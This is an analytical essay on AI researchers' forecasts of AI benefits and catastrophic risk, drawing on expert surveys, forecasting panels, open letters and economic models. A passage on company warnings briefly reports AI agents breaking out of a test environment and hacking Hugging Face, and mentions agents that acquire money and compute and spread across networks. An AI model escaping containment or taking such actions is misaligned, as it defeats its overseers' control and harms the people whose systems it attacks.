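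O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to a public debate that dwells on extreme threats. That is a fair point about priorities, but the figure is weak evidence of how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still name misinformation as the greatest worry, because it is already happening.

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked roughly half of their respondents how much concern each of eleven AI-related scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%, ahead of engineered viruses and authoritarian control, and worsening economic inequality was at 71%. These leading worries were much the same as those of the London team's respondents, but most ESPAI respondents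 also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

The 3% for existential risk also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. The team had separate categories for keeping AI aligned with human values and under human control (4.0%), for the loss of human agency or meaning (1.0%) and for unspecified fears about safety (1.6%). Together with existential risk, these come to 10%, almost as much as the largest category. The true total may be slightly lower, because the team could put one answer into up to three categories. Merging malicious use and misuse would change the ranking again, since together they come to about 20%. However the answers are grouped, most researchers worry most about what people will do with AI.

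The team concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. That fits poorly with another of its results, in which 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The team didn't define AGI or specify a date, though, so some of the 51% may have been thinking of a modest system or the very distant future.

Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, although only 5% did so, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and Tech Brew (2025) reported from the survey's first results that they saw more benefits than risks overall. Belief in very powerful AI seems to go with both more hope and more worry, but these are group figures, so the hopeful and the worried may be different people.

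### Asking about hope and worry separately

In a survey published in 2025, Bao, Calice and Brossard separately measured how AI scientists saw risks and benefits, which avoided the weakness of a single verdict. They had 2,352 respondents, about 8% of those they contacted, and used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results, shown here as percentages of each sample.

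| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 41% | 21% |
| Ambiguous | 29% | 46% |
| Positive | 21% | 4% |
| Sceptical | 10% | 25% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3% |

The largest group of scientists, about twice the size of the group with a simply positive view, expected both high risks and high benefits. Among the surveys that didn't ask for probabilities, this one best supports the ESPAI's finding that researchers are often both hopeful and worried. The support is loose, because "high risks" could mean biased hiring software or lost jobs as easily as human extinction. But the survey does show that the pattern appears even when respondents aren't asked about HLMI, given five outcome categories or invited by AI Impacts.

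Researchers had given similarly mixed answers before ChatGPT. In a 2022 survey of specialists in language processing, 36% thought that AI could cause a catastrophe on the level of a nuclear war, according to Improve the News' *Survey*. Nearly three-quarters thought that it could soon lead to revolutionary changes in society. Both figures count everyone who thought the outcome was possible, however likely they considered it. Someone who sees a 1% chance of catastrophe can agree that AI could cause one, as can someone who sees a 50% chance, so the 36% is not comparable with the share of ESPAI respondents who gave a probability above any particular threshold. Revolutionary change can be good or bad, so the second figure measures how powerful respondents thought AI could become, not how hopeful they were.

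### Hopes for particular areas of life

Between 14 August and 31 October 2024, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 1,013 experts living in the United States how AI would affect ten areas of life over the next 20 years. All had been authors or presenters at an AI-related conference in 2023 or 2024 and said that their work or research related to AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the share of experts who expected a positive impact with the share of American adults who did.

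| Area | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% |
| The environment | 36% | 20% |
| Criminal justice | 32% | 19% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| The news people get | 18% | 10% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

The experts were more hopeful than the public in every area, but a majority expected a positive impact in only four of the ten. They had high hopes for medicine and work but low expectations for news, elections and personal relationships. Their low expectations for news and elections are consistent with the ESPAI's results, in which false information and the manipulation of public opinion were the two leading concerns.

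Experts' views were mixed even on the single topic of work. Although 73% expected AI to improve how people do their jobs, 39% expected it to lead to fewer jobs and 19% expected more. If all the experts answered both questions, at least 12% must have expected both better work and fewer jobs, because 73% and 39% add up to 112%.

None of the ten areas covers human survival or human control over AI, so an expert who feared extinction would have had nowhere to record it. An expert who thought AI would probably transform medicine could answer "positive" for that area and still see a 10% chance of disaster. The questions also covered only the next 20 years. In the reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI, the pooled forecast gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, so many of Pew's experts were probably thinking of AI well short of HLMI.

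Low response rates are common even in careful polling, and Pew's survey of the public is an example. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) reports that 91% of the panel members Pew contacted took part, but that the cumulative response rate was 3% after counting people who had never joined the panel or had left it. Pew corrects for this by weighting the answers to match known facts about the American population. Survey teams can't do the same for AI researchers with much confidence because, as O'Donovan and colleagues found when they planned their survey, no ready list of everyone in the field exists.

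### How fast researchers want AI to develop

The 2023 ESPAI asked respondents which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred speed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more people preferred faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%), but three times as many chose "much faster" as "much slower".

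Although 68% of respondents were net optimists, only 39% preferred a faster pace of progress. So at least 29% of respondents were optimists who did not want to speed up, which is more than two-fifths of all the optimists. These optimists may have thought that good outcomes depend on having time to prepare, or some may have found the pace in October 2023 fast enough.

In 2024, the London team asked researchers about a more extreme position, that AI should be developed "as quickly as possible". About four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew. Someone can want somewhat faster progress and still disagree with that statement, so the result isn't evidence that views have changed since the ESPAI.

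Researchers agreed much more about safety research. In the 2023 ESPAI, 70% thought society should prioritize it more. Only 35% wanted slower progress, so at least half of the people who wanted more safety research did not want AI to slow down. Similarly, O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of 475 surveyed members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Both questions were easy to agree with because respondents did not have to say which other research should lose funding or how long a delay they would accept.

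Support for slowing AI development may have grown by late 2026. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. In the ESPAI three years earlier, 35% preferred slower progress.

Some of the difference may come from the questions, since the ESPAI asked about AI progress worldwide, while the new figure concerns only frontier systems. A researcher could want both faster progress in medical AI and a halt to the largest general models. Different samples could also produce a gap of this size without anyone changing their mind. A majority for slowing or stopping would not mean that most researchers now expect a bad outcome. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and thinks a two-year delay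 would cut it to 5% has a good reason to support the delay while still being optimistic about the outcome.

### Statements from inside AI companies

Public statements by researchers can establish that some of them hold a view, but not how many do, just as a medical case report on a single patient can establish that something happens, but not how often.

The statement with the most signatories is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by employees of frontier AI companies. It lists 1,171 signatories. Nolan (2026) put the number above 1,200 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, a day after the letter's release on 28 July. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of Anthropic's co-founders.

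The letter opens with the statement that "AI could help create a dramatically better future". The signatories then write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and they see a real risk that AI's abilities will then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing this work. They do not ask for an immediate slowdown, and they give no probabilities.

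The warnings of September 2026 were blunter. They came after OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, names the researcher as Jacob Coxon.

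Others soon gave similar warnings. Paul Christiano, who had once defended the ESPAI against the charge that it had a large response bias, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He was referring to AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks.

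Phrases such as "meaningful risk" and "entirely possible" are hard to compare with survey answers, because one reader might take "meaningful" to mean 2% and another 30%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a number in a video released in late September. Nanda put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

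Nanda's estimate of 10% was a common one among AI researchers three years earlier, though it looks extreme in a newspaper. On the 2023 ESPAI's general question about extinction or disempowerment, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Nanda spoke of extinction alone, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but the estimate would not have stood out in the survey. Nanda also judged that nobody should accept a risk of that size.

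In another video in the same collection, Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said it was "anybody's guess" whether people would end up curing cancer, losing every job or "maybe all dead". A similar answer to the five-outcome question would give substantial probability to both the best and worst outcomes.

A joint paper of 28 September also described both large benefits and large dangers. Its 22 authors included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, they argue that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months, and they urge governments to act. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, notes that such a process could speed up drug discovery and other science. In the most extreme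 case, they warn in the paper, losing control of AI could lead to human extinction.

### Why the people who speak out cannot stand for the field

The number of signatures on an open letter doesn't show how common worry is, because a letter has no response rate. If the frontier companies employed 20,000 people who could have signed, a letter would get 1,000 names whether 5% were worried and all of them signed, or 50% were worried and only a tenth of those were willing to sign. People who disagree with the letter can only leave it unsigned, as can people who are on holiday or afraid of annoying a manager.

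People can also sign the same text for different reasons. In comments published with *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that humanity must slow down to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google writes that if AI turns out to be as transformational as electricity, people should be intentional about how they introduce it. They might assign quite different probabilities to the five outcomes. The request is mild enough for both to sign, which helps to explain why it attracted so many signatures and limits what anyone can infer from them.

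The videos are an even more selective sample. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected them for a project that lets people who are worried about AI address the public directly, so researchers who think the danger is negligible are very unlikely to have taken part.

Speakers' interests can also bias their statements in either direction. Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, though the employees in the videos insisted that their concern was sincere. Executives have a reason to favor a slowdown that binds every company, since it would hurt each company less than slowing down alone. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who took part in the project, accused the companies of exaggerating how much each one's ability to slow down depends on the others. Ordinary employees may feel pressure to keep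 quiet. Participants told Reuters that the companies celebrated staff who built new models more than staff who urged caution. If so, some worried employees presumably said nothing, and the letter understates their number.

In the London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This is one reason to doubt that worried researchers were typical of the industry, at least in 2024. Two years later, company researchers were giving some of the loudest warnings. Attitudes inside companies may have changed as their systems improved. It is just as possible that many company researchers still think the public worries too much and see no reason to write an open letter.

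University researchers' views are even harder to infer from public statements, because many of them are wary of speculating about the future. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, attributes this caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising. The author writes that some colleagues, when asked, say AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon, but otherwise seem to live as before. Such researchers are unlikely to appear in a collection of warnings, so a survey may be the only way to learn what they expect.

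### What public statements add

One sincere public warning from a researcher at a leading company is enough to disprove the assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, however many colleagues disagree. Grace notes in AI Impacts' FAQ that people have often made that assumption. Some public statements may also come from people the ESPAI misses, because it doesn't invite company employees who don't publish.

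Speaking out can also require more sacrifice than answering a survey. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, whereas ESPAI takes a few minutes to complete. Coxon's warning is therefore hard to dismiss as a careless guess, although a sincere forecast can still be wrong.

Researchers who make public statements also give reasons that others can dispute, while a survey answer of five percentages includes none. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* blame competition, which discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The September paper by 22 researchers cites how quickly AI is taking over AI research. 정 reports that at Anthropic, AI wrote less than 10% of the code that developers approved in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development tasks that AI finished with people only supervising rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Other researchers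 can dispute such figures, or accept them and deny that they point to a loss of control.

The reasons researchers give can also show what a forecast depends on. Ball's warning applied only "if we do not act", and the 22 researchers propose actions such as making companies report how far they have automated their research and placing supervisors from the regulator inside them. A survey respondent who gives "extremely bad" a 10% chance may be assuming that governments will take steps like these, or that they won't. In the first case, the danger would be higher than 10% if governments did nothing.

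## Forecasting panels and the record of expert forecasts

A survey answer can depend on unstated assumptions, such as how fast AI will improve. A forecasting panel can state those assumptions in the question, ask for written reasons and question the same people again later. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this since June 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Most of the panel's experts expect AI to be good for the United States, and they think faster progress would bring both larger benefits and a higher chance of catastrophe.

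Experts have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. That is a reason to doubt the dates they forecast, but it does not show whether they are too hopeful or too worried about AI's effects on humanity.

### How the panel works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that will run for at least three years, with five or six questions about once a month. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and give written reasons for their forecasts. In the first three rounds, or "waves", they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about 16 minutes for the 2023 ESPAI. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do about 60 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests.

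For most questions, the team fixes exact rules in advance for deciding what happened, and it pays prizes for accuracy. The prizes depend on a *proper scoring rule*, under which forecasters can expect their best score if they report what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score. A forecaster who gives an event the probability *q* gets a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if it happens and *q*² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is *p* therefore expects a penalty of

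*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. ESPAI respondents got the same $50 whatever they answered.

LEAP's panel includes economists and policy experts as well as AI researchers. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three waves, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on AI policy. The computer scientists, 22% of the total, are the group most like the ESPAI's respondents. Many of the industry staff also do research, so the share of AI researchers is probably between 22% and 45%. The team weights the four groups equally in its results, which raises the researchers' probable share to between 25% and 50%.

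The computer scientists are also more prominent than most ESPAI respondents. More than half are professors, and their median number of citations is 7,100. Twenty of the industry staff worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four groups' forecasts, and few were statistically significant. However, with 76 people in each group, computer scientists and industry staff would have to differ by about 16 percentage points on a yes-or-no question for the difference to be significant. The Institute's announcements of later waves give one figure for all experts, so the results below combine the professions.

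The panel also provides rare evidence on non-response bias. People with ties to effective altruism, broadly defined to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who took part, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to join as everyone else. For the ESPAI, Paul Christiano had said that even a twofold effect of worry on participation would surprise him. The panel's figure makes an effect of that size more plausible, although ties to effective altruism are not the same as worry, and a year of paid forecasting may attract different people from a single short survey.

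Staff of leading AI companies were underrepresented, making up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both gaps, which hardly changed their main results. But those results came from the first three waves, which covered AI progress, science and everyday use. Ties to effective altruism could matter more for the later questions about catastrophe.

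### Whether AI will be good for the United States

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The panel answered this question in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

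The announcement doesn't separate neutral from negative answers among the other 42.5% of experts. Pew Research Center found a similar share of positive answers, 56%, among the experts it surveyed in 2024. Another 15% expected a negative impact, and 23% expected equal amounts of good and harm.

Among LEAP's experts, 72.7% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, and 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. If the same experts answered both questions, at least 41% expected both effects.

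### How large the impact could be

Experts in Wave 8 also used the Technological Richter Scale to forecast the size of AI's impact. The statistician and writer Nate Silver devised the scale to rank technologies by how much they change society. The next table shows the top of the scale and the average probability experts gave each level for AI in 2040. The figure in the last row is 100% minus the other three.

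| Level | Description | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity | 35% |
| 7 or lower | Technology of the decade, or less | Credit cards (level 7) | 30% |

Panellists had answered the same question in the summer of 2025. Among experts who took part both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the share who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Because these are the same people, the rise shows that some changed their minds, which comparisons between ESPAI rounds can't establish. The change was small for most of them, and about three-quarters of all participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

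The scale measures how large AI's impact will be, not whether it will be good or bad. An expert who expects AI to end disease and poverty by 2040 could choose level 10, and so could one who expects it to wipe out humanity. The 11% for level 10 could therefore be split in any proportion between extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and the rise since 2025 does not show whether experts became more hopeful or more worried.

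If only a technology at level 9 or 10 could cause an extremely good or extremely bad outcome, the experts' forecasts imply a combined probability of at most 35% for the two extremes by 2040. In the 2023 ESPAI, the mean probabilities for the two extremes added up to 32%. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the ESPAI question assumes HLMI and has no end date. Some researchers might also count the kind of growth that followed electricity, which is at level 8, as "extremely good".

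### Slow and rapid progress

In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists answered questions about catastrophes under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. A catastrophe meant AI killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks, a level close to HLMI.

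The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts for the two scenarios. The middle column shows the answers when the question assumed nothing about progress, and comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
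| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the median is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. But speed itself may not explain the whole gap. Forecasters may also have allowed for the possibility that a world in which AI advances rapidly might have weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries.

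The 10% for the rapid scenario is double the ESPAI's median of 5% for "extremely bad", but the two figures are for different events. LEAP's event includes a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which would be far short of extinction. It excludes a permanent loss of human control without mass deaths, which many ESPAI respondents would presumably call extremely bad.

On the question that produced the 0.08% forecast, at least half of LEAP's experts answered below 1%, even though Karger's experiment with percentages and odds raised the worry that people who answer in percentages rarely go that low. LEAP's experts may have made finer distinctions because they had several dates and scenarios to compare, rather than a single question about humanity's long-run future.

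Forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on how the term is defined. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Even 10% is more than 30 times LEAP's forecast of 0.3% for 2030, so the two groups very likely meant different things by catastrophe.

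LEAP's experts gave much higher odds to smaller disasters. Without any assumption about progress, the median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Assuming rapid progress raised their forecast of the cybercrime losses Americans will report to the FBI in 2031 from $46 billion to $70 billion. Under the same assumption, they saw a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

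The next wave asked the same kind of question about benefits, and the experts expected these to be greater with rapid progress too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. The experts expected annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall to 500,000 by 2050 in the rapid scenario and to 1.65 million in the slow one. They expected the world's average life satisfaction to stay almost flat in both scenarios, despite longer and richer lives.

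### How experts' dates have held up

Mathematics provides the clearest test of the dates researchers forecast. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize problems as the field's most important unsolved questions, and people had solved only one by 2025. The 2023 ESPAI asked when AI would be able to solve such a problem. Grace and colleagues found that this was one of only six tasks, out of 39, to which the pooled forecast gave less than a 50% chance within ten years. In the survey's next round, in December 2024, the median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

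In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, found by the company's AI, that the equations describing how fluids flow can break down in finite time. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) covered the result the same day.

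The forecast error is slightly larger under the ESPAI's definition, by which a task is feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year. This task may therefore have been feasible as early as 2025.

The next table compares some other forecasts with what happened. The first comes from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, and the rest are median forecasts by LEAP's experts.

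| Subject | When made | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 | 8.6% chance of the actual outcome | Reached in July 2025 |
| AI solves, or greatly helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | Aug–Sept 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Summer 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
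| Score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Nov–Dec 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software tasks AI completes with 80% success, in human working time | Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The 60% forecast gave more than even odds to something that did happen before 2040, so it was not wrong in the way a date of 2054 was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts in that wave, including 63 computer scientists and 57 industry staff. A quarter of the experts gave the event more than 81%, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. Under the Brier rule, the penalty is 0.16 for a forecast of 60%, about 0.04 for 81% and 0.49 for 30%. Such penalties can gradually separate good forecasters from bad ones, though this takes many more questions than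 one. The 2040 forecast does not show how surprising the actual date was. Todd, a panel member, had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score forecast for 2030 on a coding test shortly after the survey closed. The forecast was about five years too slow, but it was less wrong than it seems. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant five correct answers. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than it looks from the scores.

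People tend to write about forecasts that failed, so a few striking misses may not be representative. The 2022 tournament is a fairer test because its organisers scored every question they could, 38 out of 172. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's experts gave an average probability of only 24.6% to what AI went on to achieve on three benchmarks and at the Olympiad, and superforecasters gave only 9.7%. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general, since they expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

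The misses about AI are also correlated. Todd explains that progress sped up after 2024 and that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Anyone who expected it to end would have underestimated progress on almost every benchmark. The same forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right.

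### Why these errors do not show a bias towards hope or worry

Someone who underestimates the power of future AI may underestimate both its benefits and its dangers. LEAP's experts expected both longer lives and a higher chance of catastrophe if progress was rapid. If they learned that rapid progress was more likely than they had thought, they would have reason to raise both forecasts, but the record on benchmarks does not show which should rise more.

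The five-outcome question also removes part of the problem by assuming that HLMI will exist. A researcher who wrongly expected it in 2070 could still be right about its effects. The date matters only if they think it changes the outcome. Suppose they give "extremely bad" a 5% chance if HLMI arrives in 2070 and 15% if it arrives in 2035, because people would have less time to prepare. If they think the early date has a 20% chance, their answer is

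0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%.

If events persuade them that the early date has a 70% chance, the answer rises to

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 15% = 12%.

A colleague who thinks early HLMI would prevent wars and pandemics could reasonably lower the same number.

Accurate forecasters in the 2022 tournament were neither clearly more nor clearly less worried about long-term risks than inaccurate ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 scored questions and their estimates of those risks. This test is weak because many of the questions concerned slow trends or rare events, for which predicting no change worked well.

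Whether AI turns out well also depends on politics and culture, and skill at predicting technology may not carry over to them. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points to *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early forecast that was right about many technical developments but wrong in most of its predictions about politics, international relations and culture.

### Why nobody can score the five outcomes

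The Brier rule also applies to a question with five possible outcomes. If a respondent gives outcome *i* a probability of *q*ᵢ, and *o*ᵢ is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others, the penalty is the sum of (*q*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)² over all five.

The outcome values *o*ᵢ are hard to fill in. HLMI does not exist yet, and if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to record the result. Historians in 2100 could still disagree about which outcome had happened, because the question doesn't define "the long run" or "good".

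Even a clear outcome would be weak evidence for or against any one answer, because humanity will go through the arrival of HLMI only once. If things went well, a respondent who had given "extremely bad" 5% and one who had given it 25% could both claim to have been reasonable. Forecasters can show that their 5% estimates are accurate only over many questions, if about one in twenty of the events they give 5% happens.

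LEAP's questions about catastrophe are precisely defined, but they have the same problem. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, the Brier penalty is 0.0001 for an expert who said 1% and less than 0.000001 for one who said 0.08%, both practically zero. Since progress can't be both slow and rapid, at least one set of forecasts in the Wave 9 table will never be tested, and neither will the fivefold difference between the sets.

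When a question has no clear answer, panellists can be asked to predict how the panel will later judge it, but that is a different question. In its first wave, the LEAP team asked what share of panellists would judge in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. They corrected it after criticism from Yarrow and another forum writer, titotal, who argues that many respondents probably misread the question too.

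The two numbers can differ a lot. Take a panellist who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and who thinks that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it happened but 20% would report it even if it didn't. The share they should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

A similar question about HLMI, such as how many experts in 2060 will say it has been good for humanity, would have the same flaw. titotal recommends asking people what they themselves believe, which nobody needs to score, and separately asking them to forecast the panel's verdict.

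## What a mixed forecast implies in theory

A researcher can think that HLMI will probably turn out well and still consider it a bad bet, because whether HLMI is good on average depends on both how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. The surveys did not ask how good or bad each outcome would be.

Economists have estimated how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth and longer lives. Their answers range from far below 1% to above 90%. The 5% chance that the median AI researcher gives an "extremely bad" outcome is therefore much too high under some assumptions and easily acceptable under others.

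### More likely good, but bad on average

Take a respondent who gives the five outcomes, from best to worst, 30%, 35%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Good outcomes get 65% and bad ones 15%, so this person is clearly a net optimist. With the weights of +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2 that Zhang and colleagues used, the average is

2 × 0.30 + 0.35 − 0.10 − 2 × 0.05 = +0.75.

If the weight for "extremely bad" is −20 and the others stay the same, the average becomes

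2 × 0.30 + 0.35 − 0.10 − 20 × 0.05 = −0.15.

The respondent's probabilities are the same, and they are still a net optimist, but HLMI is now bad on average. The other four outcomes contribute +0.85, so the average becomes negative once the weight for the worst outcome falls below −0.85 ÷ 0.05 = −17.

This break-even weight is very sensitive to the small probability assigned to "extremely bad". If the respondent really believed 1%, and partition dependence moved four percentage points from "neutral" to "extremely bad", the break-even weight for their real belief would be −85 instead of −17. For the mean answers in the 2023 survey, the break-even weight is about −6.

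An outcome's weight is its value relative to "neutral", on a scale where "on balance good" is 1. Someone who gives "extremely bad" a weight of −17 would be indifferent between a neutral future and a gamble with 17 chances in 18 of an "on balance good" future and one chance in 18 of an extremely bad one. A person who counts only the deaths of everyone now alive might accept that gamble, while someone who also counts the generations that would never be born might refuse it even if the chance of an extremely bad future were one in a million.

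Large stakes can also favour HLMI. If "extremely good" meant the end of disease and poverty for all future generations, a weight of +100 might be more reasonable than +2. The respondent's break-even weight would then be −605.

The survey teams had good reasons not to collect such weights. AI researchers know more than most people about what AI may become able to do, but they have no special authority on how much worse extinction is than a dictatorship. Each category is also too broad for a single weight. Still, without weights, nobody can calculate how many of the 68% who were net optimists in 2023 would consider HLMI good on average.

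### How much risk growth is worth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2023) avoids this problem by using the tradeoffs people already make between money and danger. The amount Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year.

In Jones's simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year while it runs, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(0.1*T*), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−0.01*T*). Another year is worthwhile as long as

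annual risk × value of a year of life < annual growth,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of annual consumption. At first the left side is 1% × 6 = 6%, which is less than 10%, so society should switch the AI on. As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly, and they should switch the AI off once that value reaches 10. If the annual risk were 2%, the left side would start at 12% and they should never switch it on. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

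The best time to stop running the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with gamma (γ). When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2. With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%.

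Jones's second model involves a single decision about whether to use AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, either everyone dies at once or growth rises permanently. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking for different rewards.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and 200-year lives |
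|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

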